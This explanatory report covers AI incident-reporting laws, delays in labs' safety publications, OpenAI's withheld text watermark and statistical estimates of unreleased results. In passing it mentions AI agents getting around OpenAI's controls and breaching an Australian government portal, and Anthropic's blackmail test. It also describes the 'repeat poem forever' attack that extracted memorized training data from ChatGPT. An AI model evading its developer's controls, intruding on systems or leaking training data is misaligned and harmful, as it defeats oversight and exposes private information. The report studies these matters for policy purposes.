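Three sets of rules directly address incidents involving the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Do the reports become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
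| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" (defined below) | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | No, but the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No, but the office will issue yearly reports |
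| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as one of four things: death or injury from someone stealing or tampering with a model, death or injury from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

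None of the incidents in the table above killed or injured anyone, so only the rule on deception could apply to them. The Hugging Face incident fits that rule best, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls in ways that the test was not meant to provoke. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company or only defeated its security, and how much the incident raised the risk of catastrophe. The law counts the deadline from discovery, and it can be hard to say when a company of several thousand people has discovered something. If the rule applied to the Hugging Face incident, a deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4, while one counted from the June 27 alert would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion.

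The EU code is broader, since a serious cyberattack involving a model is enough to trigger a report. Under its five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by about August 17, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the code covers models that a company has put on the European market, and the agent was an experimental model used inside OpenAI to research an Australian question, so it is doubtful that the deadline applied. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Australian agency might not have learned of it.

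Australia had no comparable rule. A September 18 briefing for the responsible minister described the breach as having no regulatory implications. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken the law. The government set up a task force to look for gaps in the reporting rules. It planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right people, and that OpenAI's report had failed on these counts.

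OpenAI has begun to prepare for such rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on identifying "critical safety incidents", the term used in SB 53, and on reporting them outside the company. It is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. The company said in a post on X, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents.

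### Do any of these rules cover research results?

Incident rules don't cover research, because a new training method or interpretability tool doesn't cause harm. The closest rules cover tests of particular models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A model card published three weeks after launch, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now break this rule unless the company could show that it had released the model mainly for others to evaluate. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but these stay confidential.

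Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office a report on each model they release, with its evaluation results and a description of their safety measures. Of the three, the code comes closest to covering safety methods. A regulator reading such a report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have learned more than the public did about the model's training on scenarios like the blackmail test. The code asks companies to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

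None of the three sets of rules would have required OpenAI to explain rule-based rewards sooner, Anthropic to publish its autoencoder before relying on it in an audit, or Google to warn other companies sooner about the weakness it had found in a common type of probe. AI companies have no legal duty to warn anyone about a weakness they find in a widely used safety method, whereas a software company that finds a security hole in a widely used program is expected to warn the program's maintainers.

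## Why do results come out late, and when is a delay justified?

People who find security holes in software usually warn the owner privately and allow a fixed period for repairs before publishing. In 2023, a team that included Google DeepMind researchers did this after finding a flaw in ChatGPT.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* came out on November 28, 140 days after the first sign of the problem. According to the post, one of the researchers was working on another paper on July 11 when he or she noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely if a prompt told it to keep saying "poem". The team didn't understand why until July 31, when they found that long passages of its output matched The Pile, a public collection of text used for training models. They spent the next 30 days preparing a draft, which they sent to OpenAI on August 30, and published after a 90-day notice period.

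The attack consisted only of asking ChatGPT to repeat "poem" forever. Eventually it would start producing text it had memorized in training, in one case a real person's email address and phone number. The researchers extracted several megabytes of this text for about $200. To check that it wasn't made up, they compared the output with roughly 10 terabytes of older internet text. In their strongest setup, more than 5% of the output matched that older text exactly in runs of at least 50 tokens.

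### Where a lab's own results lose time

A lab that studies its own model has no other developer to warn before publishing, but its results can be delayed at more stages. The first is writing the paper. A company can use a method as soon as it works, but a paper has to convince outsiders, which can take experiments the product never needed. To publish rule-based rewards, for example, OpenAI's researchers had to train other models for comparison and repair the data for one of them, none of which affected how well ChatGPT worked.

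Checks on newer models also take time, though they can make the result more useful. Anthropic's paper on training Claude with difficult advice includes a comparison with the Claude 4.6 models, which was impossible before those models existed. The comparison gave readers more reason to think that Sonnet 4.5's good scores came partly from training on material similar to the test.

Companies usually hold safety results about a model until its launch, and they have some freedom to decide what counts as a launch. Google called the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview, but British lawmakers still objected to the three-week wait for its model card. In a letter reported in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the six-page card lacked substantive detail on outside testing.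 Google DeepMind defended itself in a statement to Fortune.

Internal review can also delay results. Managers, lawyers and communications staff can each ask for changes, and any of them may have a reason to oppose publication. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, academics who work with AI companies also typically need the company's approval to publish, and their access is highly constrained.

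### The embargo at Google DeepMind

The most detailed account of such a review concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now had to convince several colleagues before publishing, and "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) faced a six-month embargo before publication.

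*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes a report in which three former scientists said Google DeepMind was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or show Gemini's weaknesses against rivals such as GPT-4. The company was apparently also reluctant to publish research on its rivals' weaknesses. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions that it held back research on flaws in OpenAI's models, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says it blocked some papers on other firms' vulnerabilities to avoid looking "hostile".

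DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. ITdaily adds that the company acknowledged a change of policy but still shared a lot of research. The change followed DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other big AI research group.

Google has an obvious reason to want such a policy. Its researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it while Google was slow to profit from it.

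The scientists spoke anonymously, and some had left because of the restrictions, so they may have described the worst cases. They were also talking about generative AI as a whole. A paper on making Gemini faster is clearly "strategic", but it's unclear how many safety papers counted as strategic. Google does sometimes publish unfavorable results about Gemini. Its paper on probes, for example, reported how often Gemini 2.5 Flash missed disguised attacks.

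The 2023 paper on ChatGPT publicly exposed a flaw in a rival's product, and the scientists said DeepMind had become unwilling to release papers of that kind. If their account is right, a DeepMind team that found the same flaw in 2025 might have had trouble publishing the finding, even after giving OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw.

### Publishing at OpenAI and Anthropic

No comparable investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic exists, only remarks by a few current and former employees. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that the number of obstacles to publishing grew over several years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Another former employee recalled that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created to work on controlling very capable AI and later disbanded, was mostly free to publish. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI's reviewers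 worried more about policy papers, which journalists and legislators can read, than about technical ones.

A prominent technical employee at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025, a senior researcher there similarly said that staff were generally very free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

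Neither company has described its review in enough detail for anyone to check these remarks. The clearest changes in 2026 concern what the companies must or will disclose, such as the deadlines OpenAI set itself in September for reporting misalignment. In October, OpenAI released a type of tool it had held back for about three years.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

A language model writes by choosing each token from several plausible candidates. A text watermark uses a secret key to nudge these choices, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers can't see but a detector with the same key can find. The watermark works badly where the model has little choice, as in a standard line of code or a famous phrase.

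The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked on a watermark for AI-generated content during a two-year safety project at OpenAI. At the end of 2022, he said that OpenAI would present the work in more detail in the coming months, but it didn't. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

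A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been debating its text detector for about two years and that the tool had been ready for release for about one. A person familiar with the project told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). The method was reportedly 99.9% effective on long enough texts.

In OpenAI's surveys, people around the world favored AI detection by four to one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). But among ChatGPT users, 30% said they would switch to another chatbot if OpenAI used the tool, and 69% expected it to lead to false accusations of cheating, as Digital Trends reported. At a meeting in early June 2024, staff decided to look at less controversial alternatives.

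In an August 4, 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that it had a text watermarking tool and gave its reasons for waiting to release it. The watermark survived paraphrasing, but anyone could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It might stigmatize people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms over a large volume of text. OpenAI was also prioritizing images and audio, which it considered riskier. The update didn't mention that watermarking might drive users away.

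The order of OpenAI's later releases matches the last of these reasons. OpenAI added a watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. On October 5 it announced a text watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) and presented the watermark as a response to the EU AI Act.

The Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way since August 2, 2026, but services already on the market had until December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. OpenAI switched the watermark on in November, according to a Le Monde report cited in Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*. It covers EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers elsewhere can turn it on, but it is off by default.

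The weaknesses OpenAI described in 2024 remain. The new watermark, textGrain, has a false alarm rate of 1%. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, reports that the detector finds it in about 95% of passages of around 300 words and 80% of passages of around 150 words. In one test, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17%.

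Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. If the ChatGPT essays are unedited, the detector catches about 95 of them. It also flags about 9 of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, so roughly one accusation in 12 is false. If the students who used ChatGPT replaced a quarter of the words, the detector catches about 17, and the 9 false alarms are about a third of all accusations.

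OpenAI's worry about false accusations was therefore reasonable, and because of it the company still gives the detector only to researchers and expert organizations that it approves. But it has now deployed a watermark with much the same weaknesses, and only where the law requires one, which suggests the weaknesses weren't the main obstacle. A company that marks its text while its rivals don't may lose users to them, and the Act largely removes this problem within the EU by binding everyone. Anthropic, under the same law, chose to mark text worldwide for all the models it has launched since August 2.

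OpenAI's reasons from 2024 also apply only to using the watermark on customers' text, and a company can publish a method without using it. The main reason to keep the method secret was a fear, also reported by Digital Trends, that developers would reverse engineer the watermark and build tools to remove it. This was a weak reason if only the key has to be secret. The blog post *Text Watermarking* (2026) points out that a provider has to hide only the seed of its random number generator.

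Google published its own text watermark in Nature in October 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI's tool was reportedly ready. OpenAI's lead was therefore 14 months at most, but its delay lasted about 38 months, until it published a paper on textGrain in October 2026. The tool from 2023 may still be unpublished, since textGrain could be a different method.

### Which explanation fits which delay?

Each explanation for a delay implies something about which results should be late, so it's possible to check them, roughly, against the documented cases.

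| Explanation | Results that should be late | When the delay should end | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Practical work that staff already use | When someone finds time | FeedME, rule-based rewards | Facts that take one sentence to state |
| Competition | Methods that improve a product or would cost users | When rivals catch up or must do the same | DeepMind's embargo, the text watermark | Safe-completions, described at launch |
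| Reputation | Failures, and anything that weakens a good result | When outsiders find out or the lab has a fix | OpenAI's incidents | Anthropic's blackmail results |
| Danger of misuse | Ways to attack a model | When a defense exists, or never | Google's private probe thresholds | Most of the long delays, which concern defenses |
| Fair warning | Flaws in another company's system | After a fixed period | The ChatGPT extraction paper | Any delay about a lab's own model |

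Fair warning is the easiest to confirm, because the researchers announced the period and kept to it exactly. It can't explain much else, though.

The risk of misuse seems to explain little of the delay. If it were the usual reason, labs would publish attacks slowly and defenses quickly, but the longest documented delays are for defenses. A lab's description of how it trains a model to refuse requests for help building bombs is of limited use to someone who wants to build one. It could help an attacker find gaps, but OpenAI and Anthropic eventually published such descriptions. Misuse may matter more for results that labs have never released, which don't appear in the table.

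I think the effort of publishing probably explains most ordinary delays. That fits the former OpenAI employee's remark that much of the company's practical safety work never becomes a paper. It would also explain why OpenAI described the judge behind rule-based rewards on the day GPT-4 came out but took another 16 months to publish the measurements. The explanation is hard to test, though, because almost any delay is compatible with people being busy. It also explains a missing paper much better than a missing sentence, such as in the passage on Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score, where Anthropic could have mentioned the similar training scenarios in a dozen words.

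Carelessness could explain that omission, since the team that wrote the card did mention the scenarios elsewhere. Concern for reputation could too, but Anthropic's record is mixed, since it published the blackmail results for its own model and drew a lot of hostile coverage for them. The pattern is clearer at OpenAI, which admitted to failures much sooner when outsiders already knew about them. Its former policy researcher's remark about problems without solutions would also lead us to expect this, because a lab with no fix to announce has a reason to wait.

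Competition can delay a result in two ways. Google wanted to stop rivals from using its ideas, a reason that no longer applies once a rival finds the same thing. OpenAI feared that its watermark would drive away customers, and a rival's discovery doesn't remove that risk. Google's Nature paper didn't visibly change OpenAI's plans, but a law that applied to everyone did.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers some evidence on the two commercial motives together. It argues that companies have reasons to avoid publicizing findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. It found that 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical use and misinformation, compared with 6% for leading universities. This small difference is weak evidence of suppression, and companies may choose other topics. But universities can't see the companies' user data,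 which may be why they also publish little on these subjects.

### When is a delay justified?

Delay does the most good when someone uses the time to protect people. OpenAI fixed the word-repetition trick during the 90 days, and by the time 404 Media published *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, its reporters could no longer reproduce it. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had noticed the flaw in more than a billion hours of use. Waiting therefore probably did little harm, and publishing at once would have given an inexpensive attack to anyone who wanted strangers' phone numbers.

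The usual objection to a notice period is that it produces a patch and a false sense of safety, but this is a better argument for publishing after 90 days than for publishing on the first day. The patch stopped the easiest version of the attack, and publication then made the deeper problem known to everyone else. Blocking one prompt doesn't stop a model from having memorized its training data, and another prompt might bring it out. The researchers had warned about this, and after publication a reporter for The Decoder could still get memorized text out of the same family of models through Microsoft's cloud service, according to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. The team had also sent early drafts to the makers of the open models it studied, so OpenAI wasn't the only developer with a warning.

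Delay can also make results more reliable, because the lab has time to check them. Anthropic's full paper on the autoencoder covered the tool's errors, and a paper rushed out in February might have misled people. But Anthropic was already publishing findings from the tool by then, and outsiders with the code could have helped look for errors. If a lab is confident enough in a tool to cite it in a safety assessment, I don't think the need for more checks is a good reason to withhold the method, as long as the lab labels it unfinished.

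Delay mainly harms other developers, who go on training models without a remedy that already exists. Inoculation prompting, for example, takes only one line in a training prompt. If Anthropic had withheld it for six months, every company training on flawed programming tasks would have risked teaching its models wider misconduct during that time.

A defender of delay could reply that other companies wouldn't necessarily have used the remedy. News may also travel between labs in San Francisco anyway, when people change jobs or meet at parties, but that helps a university group in Europe or a developer in China much less.

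Duplicated work is a weaker argument against delay, because two teams that solve the same problem separately waste some effort but also check each other's results. The independent work on inoculation prompting by Tan and colleagues made the idea more credible than one company's report alone would have. Still, a team can only choose to replicate a result it knows about, and may otherwise spend a year duplicating it unintentionally.

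The best defense of commercial secrecy is that safety research costs money. If rivals can copy every method immediately, a company gains less by inventing one, and managers may move researchers to more profitable projects. A six-month head start might be justified if the research would not be done without it. But a company that uses a safety method gets a more reliable product even if rivals copy it, and a good publication record helps it recruit. An embargo can make recruiting harder. "If you're not allowed to publish, that's a career killer for a researcher," one scientist told the Financial Times, and some DeepMind researchers left.

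I would judge an embargo on safety work mostly by what happens during it. A six-month delay protects only the company if nobody uses the time to fix anything or warn anyone. An open-ended wait, like the one for OpenAI's watermark, is worse because outsiders can't tell when or whether it will end. Labs could also share a result privately with each other before publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest labs, has arranged an agreement for exchanging safety information. Sharing this way could get a fix to the other big developers within days, without alerting attackers or embarrassing anyone. But the agreement doesn't help universities and small companies, and because its full text isn't public, outsiders can't see what the members have promised to share.

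## What can disclosed delays tell us about results not yet released?

Delays are known only for results that labs have already released. Outsiders have to estimate how many results a lab is still holding from those delays and from how often the lab publishes. The calculation is simple, but the known delays are a biased sample, and most of the biases make the estimate too low.

### From lags to a stock

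The stock depends on how many results a lab gets and how long it keeps them. To calculate it, take each past month in turn, and multiply the number of results the lab obtained that month by the share of results that are still unreleased after that much time. Then add up the months. In symbols, the stock N at time T is

N(T) = ∫₀^∞ λ(T − d) S(d) dd

where λ(T − d) is the rate at which the lab was getting results d months before T, and S(d) is the share of results still unreleased d months after the lab obtained them.

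Suppose a lab produces 100 results a year, spread evenly, and releases 50% of them after 6 months, 30% after 18 months and 20% after 36 months. At any given moment, it holds all 50 results from the last 6 months, half of the 100 from the 12 months before that, and a fifth of the 150 from the 18 months before that. That makes 50 + 50 + 30 = 130 unreleased results.

A shorter way to get 130 is to multiply the 100 results a year by the average lag, which is (50 × 6 + 30 × 18 + 20 × 36) ÷ 100 = 15.6 months, or 1.3 years. This uses Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, under which the number of things waiting in a steady state equals the rate at which they arrive times their average wait. The law holds however unevenly the waits are spread, but only if the rate and the distribution of lags have stayed the same for long enough, which is doubtful for AI labs.

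It also requires the true average lag, and outsiders don't have that.

### Why released results make lags look short

Suppose a lab obtains 100 results on a single day and publishes each in a paper that states that date. An outsider who looks one year later finds 50 papers, each with a lag of 6 months, and concludes that the lab takes 6 months to publish. After two years, the outsider finds 30 more papers, each with a lag of 18 months, and the average rises to (50 × 6 + 30 × 18) ÷ 80 = 10.5 months. The average reaches its true value of 15.6 months only after three years, when the last 20 papers come out.

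Disclosed delays cover only results that have already been released, a limitation statisticians call right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates it with people who died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on March 20 appears in that data only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on March 31 only if they died within 5. The later patients therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease hadn't changed.

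The same effect could explain part of an apparent trend towards faster publication among AI labs. OpenAI took 16 to 20 months to explain rule-based rewards, which it first used on a product in March 2023, while Anthropic published the training methods it adopted from September 2025 onwards within about eight months. But by November 2026, nobody could have observed a lag of more than about 14 months for a method first used in September 2025. A method that Anthropic started using that month but won't publish until 2028 would be missing from the comparison.

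When a lab is growing, papers with short delays are overrepresented among its releases, which shortens the visible delays further. A paper released today after a long delay dates from when the lab was smaller and had fewer results, while one released after a short delay comes from its recent, larger output.

To see how much this matters, suppose a lab's output doubles every year and has reached 20 results a year. Suppose also that every unreleased result has the same chance of coming out in any given month, however long it has waited, and that the average wait is 12 months. (Lags like these follow what is called an exponential distribution.) With growth at a continuous rate g, which is ln 2 or 0.693 a year when output doubles yearly, and a true average lag of μ years, the formulas are

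Visible average lag = μ ÷ (1 + gμ)

Stock = current output × μ ÷ (1 + gμ)

The visible lag is 1 ÷ 1.693 = 0.59 years, or 7.1 months, although the true average is 12 months. The stock of unreleased results is 20 ÷ 1.693 = 11.8. The lab also releases 11.8 results a year, fewer than it now produces, because most of them date from when it produced less. An outsider who estimates the stock by multiplying this release rate by the visible lag gets 11.8 × 0.59 = 7.0, which is about 40% too low.

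The error comes entirely from using the visible lag. With exponential lags, multiplying the release rate by the true average lag gives the right answer even while the lab is growing (11.8 × 1 year = 11.8). Multiplying the lab's current output by the true lag gives 20, which is too high because the lab produced less in earlier years.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when an outbreak is growing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* reports that studies of delays rarely dealt correctly with truncation or with this effect, which the paper calls dynamical bias, and that the errors were large enough to affect many later uses of the estimates.

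### How epidemiologists correct for missing cases

The usual corrections come from AIDS research in the 1980s and early 1990s. The statisticians Kalbfleisch and Lawless wanted to know how long people infected by blood transfusions took to develop AIDS, but they could study only patients who already had it. Lagakos and colleagues described an estimator for the same kind of data that works backwards from the longest delays, because those can be observed only in the oldest cases.

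The example below shows how this would work if the invented lab obtained 100 results at the start of each of three years and an outsider checked at the end of the third year.

| Results obtained | Time since then | Released after 6 months | Released after 18 months | Released after 36 months | Still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 36 months | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Start of year 2 | 24 months | 50 | 30 | Too early | 20 |
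| Start of year 3 | 12 months | 50 | Too early | Too early | 50 |

The outsider can't see the last column. The other columns contain 230 papers with an average lag of 11.7 months, and 65% of them took only 6 months. The correction goes as follows:

1. Only the results from year 1 have had time to show a 36-month lag. Of those 100 papers, 20 took that long, so 80% of papers take 18 months or less.
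2. The results from years 1 and 2 have had time to show an 18-month lag. Between them, 160 papers came out within 18 months, and 60 of these took the full 18 months. So of the papers that take 18 months or less, 62.5% take 6.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so half of all papers take 6 months. The other shares are 30% and 20%, and the average is 15.6 months, which is correct.

The outsider can then estimate the stock of unreleased results. The lab should by now have released half of the results it obtained a year ago. It has released 50, so there were probably 100, and 50 are still to come. For results obtained two years ago, the 80 papers released should be 80% of the total, which leaves 20. The estimated stock is therefore 70. As *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay* describes, health agencies make the same adjustment when they count new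 HIV diagnoses. They estimate the proportion of cases already reported and scale up the count. *Nowcast-It*, which presents a tool for tracking epidemics, traces its method back to actuaries, who have to estimate how much an insurer will owe on claims it hasn't yet paid.

An outsider would struggle to apply this correction to an AI lab because it needs the date of each result, and most papers don't give one. It also needs many old results, since in the example the share of 36-month lags depends entirely on year 1. Seaman and colleagues advise cutting off the analysis at a shorter delay when few cases are old enough to show the longest delays. Very few of the AI cases with known dates began before 2024, so they are a weak basis for estimating how common two- or three-year lags are.

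The method also can't estimate the most recent work. The invented lab releases nothing within 6 months, so for results it obtained three months ago, the outsider would have to divide zero released papers by an expected released share of zero. To fill that gap, the outsider would have to assume that the lab's output has stayed about the same or is growing at some steady rate.

Knowing the rate at which cases arise can also help. Seaman and colleagues give an example in which cases arise in one of two periods and are reported either immediately or one period later. By the end of the second period, researchers have seen 10 undelayed cases and 10 delayed cases from the first period, and none from the second. Judging by the delays alone, half of all cases seem to have no delay. But if the researchers know that both periods produced similar numbers of cases, that estimate implies that about 10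 cases from the second period should already have appeared. Since none have, delays are probably longer than they look. Similarly, if a lab's safety papers stopped coming, an outsider who knew that the safety team had kept the same size and projects would have reason to suspect longer delays.

### When a lab changes its policy

Kalbfleisch and Lawless's method, like most later ones, assumes that delays don't change over time, but a single decision by managers at an AI lab can change them.

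Suppose a lab produces four papers a month and releases each one three months after getting the result, so it has 12 unreleased papers at any time. It then adds a six-month embargo to every finished paper. For the next six months it releases nothing, and the unreleased stock grows to 36. During this period, an outsider who estimates the stock by multiplying the current release rate by the last known lag gets zero, even as the stock reaches its peak. When releases resume, the lag is nine months, and 4 × 9 gives the correct figure of 36.

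This might have happened at Google DeepMind, where former staff in April 2025 described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers, but the publication counts are ambiguous. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggested that the company might be publishing less on purpose. But Microsoft and three of the six universities in the study also published noticeably less, which an embargo at DeepMind can't explain, and the researchers thought DeepMind's shift towards building products was probably involved too.

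The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, includes a tally of research relevant to extreme risks. It lists 13 DeepMind papers in 2023, 11 in 2024, 9 in 2025, and 7 in the first five months of 2026. An embargo would produce a slow 2025 and a quick start to 2026, as the lab first held papers back and then released them. But with numbers this small, the pattern could also be due to chance or to a change in who was counting, since the institute took over the tally from an outside researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, for papers after July 2025.

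A drop in publications can mean that a lab is getting fewer results, holding them longer, or no longer releasing some of them. Each would affect the stock of unreleased results very differently, but the number of papers alone doesn't show which is happening.

### Results that will never come out

No correction can recover results that a lab will never release. Suppose the lab in the table had obtained 200 results a year and decided never to publish half of them. The outsider would see the same 230 papers with the same lags. The correction would still give an average lag of 15.6 months and a stock of 70, which are right for the results that will come out, but it would miss the other 300.

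Seaman and colleagues prove more generally that if some delays outlast the period of observation, or never end, the data show only the delays of cases that finish within that period. The same data could arise whether those cases make up almost none of the total, all of it, or any proportion in between.

Researchers can get around this by assuming that delays follow a particular curve, such as an exponential, and extending the curve past the last observation. But a good fit to the observed delays is no evidence that the extension is right. Seaman and colleagues describe a disease in which most deaths come quickly but a few patients survive for a long time on ventilators. Early data would fit a smooth curve well and show no sign of the second group. A lab could similarly publish ordinary papers within a year and withhold a smaller set of sensitive results for five years or forever.

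### Which delays become known

Truncation and growth would bias estimates of the delay even if every paper gave a complete history. But a lab's staff choose whether to mention that they were using a method before they published it, and outsiders can calculate the lag only if the staff do so or if other evidence reveals the date.

Suppose a lab publishes ten papers, and in five of them it discloses that it had already used the results, on average for 12 months before publication. If the lab published the other five within 3 months of getting the results, the average lag for all ten is at most 7.5 months. If it used those five results for two years without disclosing it, the average is 18 months. An outsider sees the same five lags in both cases.

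It's hard to say whether the known AI cases overstate or understate the typical delay. A company has some reason to mention long use, because "we have relied on this for over a year" makes a method sound proven. Long delays also attract attention, as when newspapers reported on OpenAI's unreleased watermark, while timely publication doesn't. Both effects would make the known delays longer than average. But a lab has little to gain from announcing how long it knew about an embarrassing result, and that would make the known delays shorter. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel.

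Medicine has much better evidence on how the content of a result affects its delay. Researchers can start from a list of studies that ethics committees approved, or that appear in a public register, and check years later which ones led to a paper. The list exists before anyone knows the results, so it includes studies that were never published, and AI labs have no equivalent.

The largest summary is Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, a 2024 review of 204 reports that together followed 165,135 trials. Only 53% of the trials had published their results in a journal, and the median time from the end of a trial to publication was 2.1 years. Trials with statistically significant results in favor of the treatment took 2 years on average, while those with negative or null results took 2.6 years.

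Positive trials were also more likely to be published at all, with odds 2.69 times as high. At those odds, if half of the negative trials were published, about 73% of the positive ones would be. The review's ratio for speed of publication was 1.92, so at any given time, an unpublished positive trial was roughly twice as likely to come out soon as an unpublished negative one. The speed estimate rests on only four studies, and the estimate for publication on 19.

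*Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* reports a larger gap in one group of studies, where the median time to publication was 25 months for positive results and 38.5 months for negative ones. In another group, the average was 62 months for positive results, 78 for inconclusive results and 82 for negative results. These longer times are measured from approval, so they include the time taken to do the study.

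Suppose an organization gets equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable results, and takes 2 years to release the favorable ones and 2.6 years to release the unfavorable ones. By Little's law, 57% of its unreleased results will be unfavorable, even if it eventually publishes everything. With lags of 25 and 38.5 months, the share is 61%. Meanwhile, the recent literature looks a little more favorable than the truth, an effect researchers call time-lag bias.

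Two of the medical findings suggest that AI labs might behave like the sponsors of clinical trials. Industry-funded trials were less likely to be published than those with other funding, and took longer. The delay also doesn't seem to come mainly from journals. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* followed a set of trials and found that negative results were published less often and later than positive ones, but in equally influential journals, so editors probably weren't rejecting them for being negative. The researchers and sponsors were presumably slower to submit them. AI labs release most of their work as blog posts and preprints, with no editor involved, so any selection happens inside the company.

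The comparison with clinical trials has limits. A trial has a clear start, a planned end and one main question, so it is easy to tell whether its result was positive and whether it was published. Much of a lab's work is quick experiments that nobody planned to publish. It is also harder to say which safety results are unfavorable, since a paper showing that a model can deceive its users is bad news about the product but good for the researchers.

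### An estimate from published papers

Even so, the formula can give a rough idea of how many safety papers are awaiting release. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, or about 2.6 a month over 31 months. The count covers papers found on the companies' websites and preprints whose first author worked at one of the three.

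The Future of Life Institute counted 22 papers for the same three companies in 2023, 34 in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 from January to May 2026, or 4 a month. The number grew by about 30% a year from 2023 to 2025.

The average lag is much less certain. The delay between first use and full release can be measured for five AI methods, two from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. It averages 9 months, ranging from 3 months for the natural language autoencoder to 16 for rule-based rewards. These figures are probably too low because they start from the first known use, which came after the result itself. But the five methods were also important enough for a company to use, and most safety papers aren't about such methods. The visible average could reasonably be anywhere from 3 months, if most teams write up their work at once, to 18 months, if rule-based rewards were typical.

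The first two results columns in the table apply Little's law directly to these rates and lags. The last column is the release rate multiplied by the true lag, which is calculated from the visible lag by assuming exponential lags and growth of 30% a year.

| Visible average lag | Stock in July 2024 | Stock at the end of May 2026, ignoring growth | The same, corrected for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
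| 3 months | 8 papers | 12 papers | 13 papers |
| 9 months | 23 papers | 36 papers | 45 papers |
| 18 months | 46 papers | 72 papers | 119 papers |

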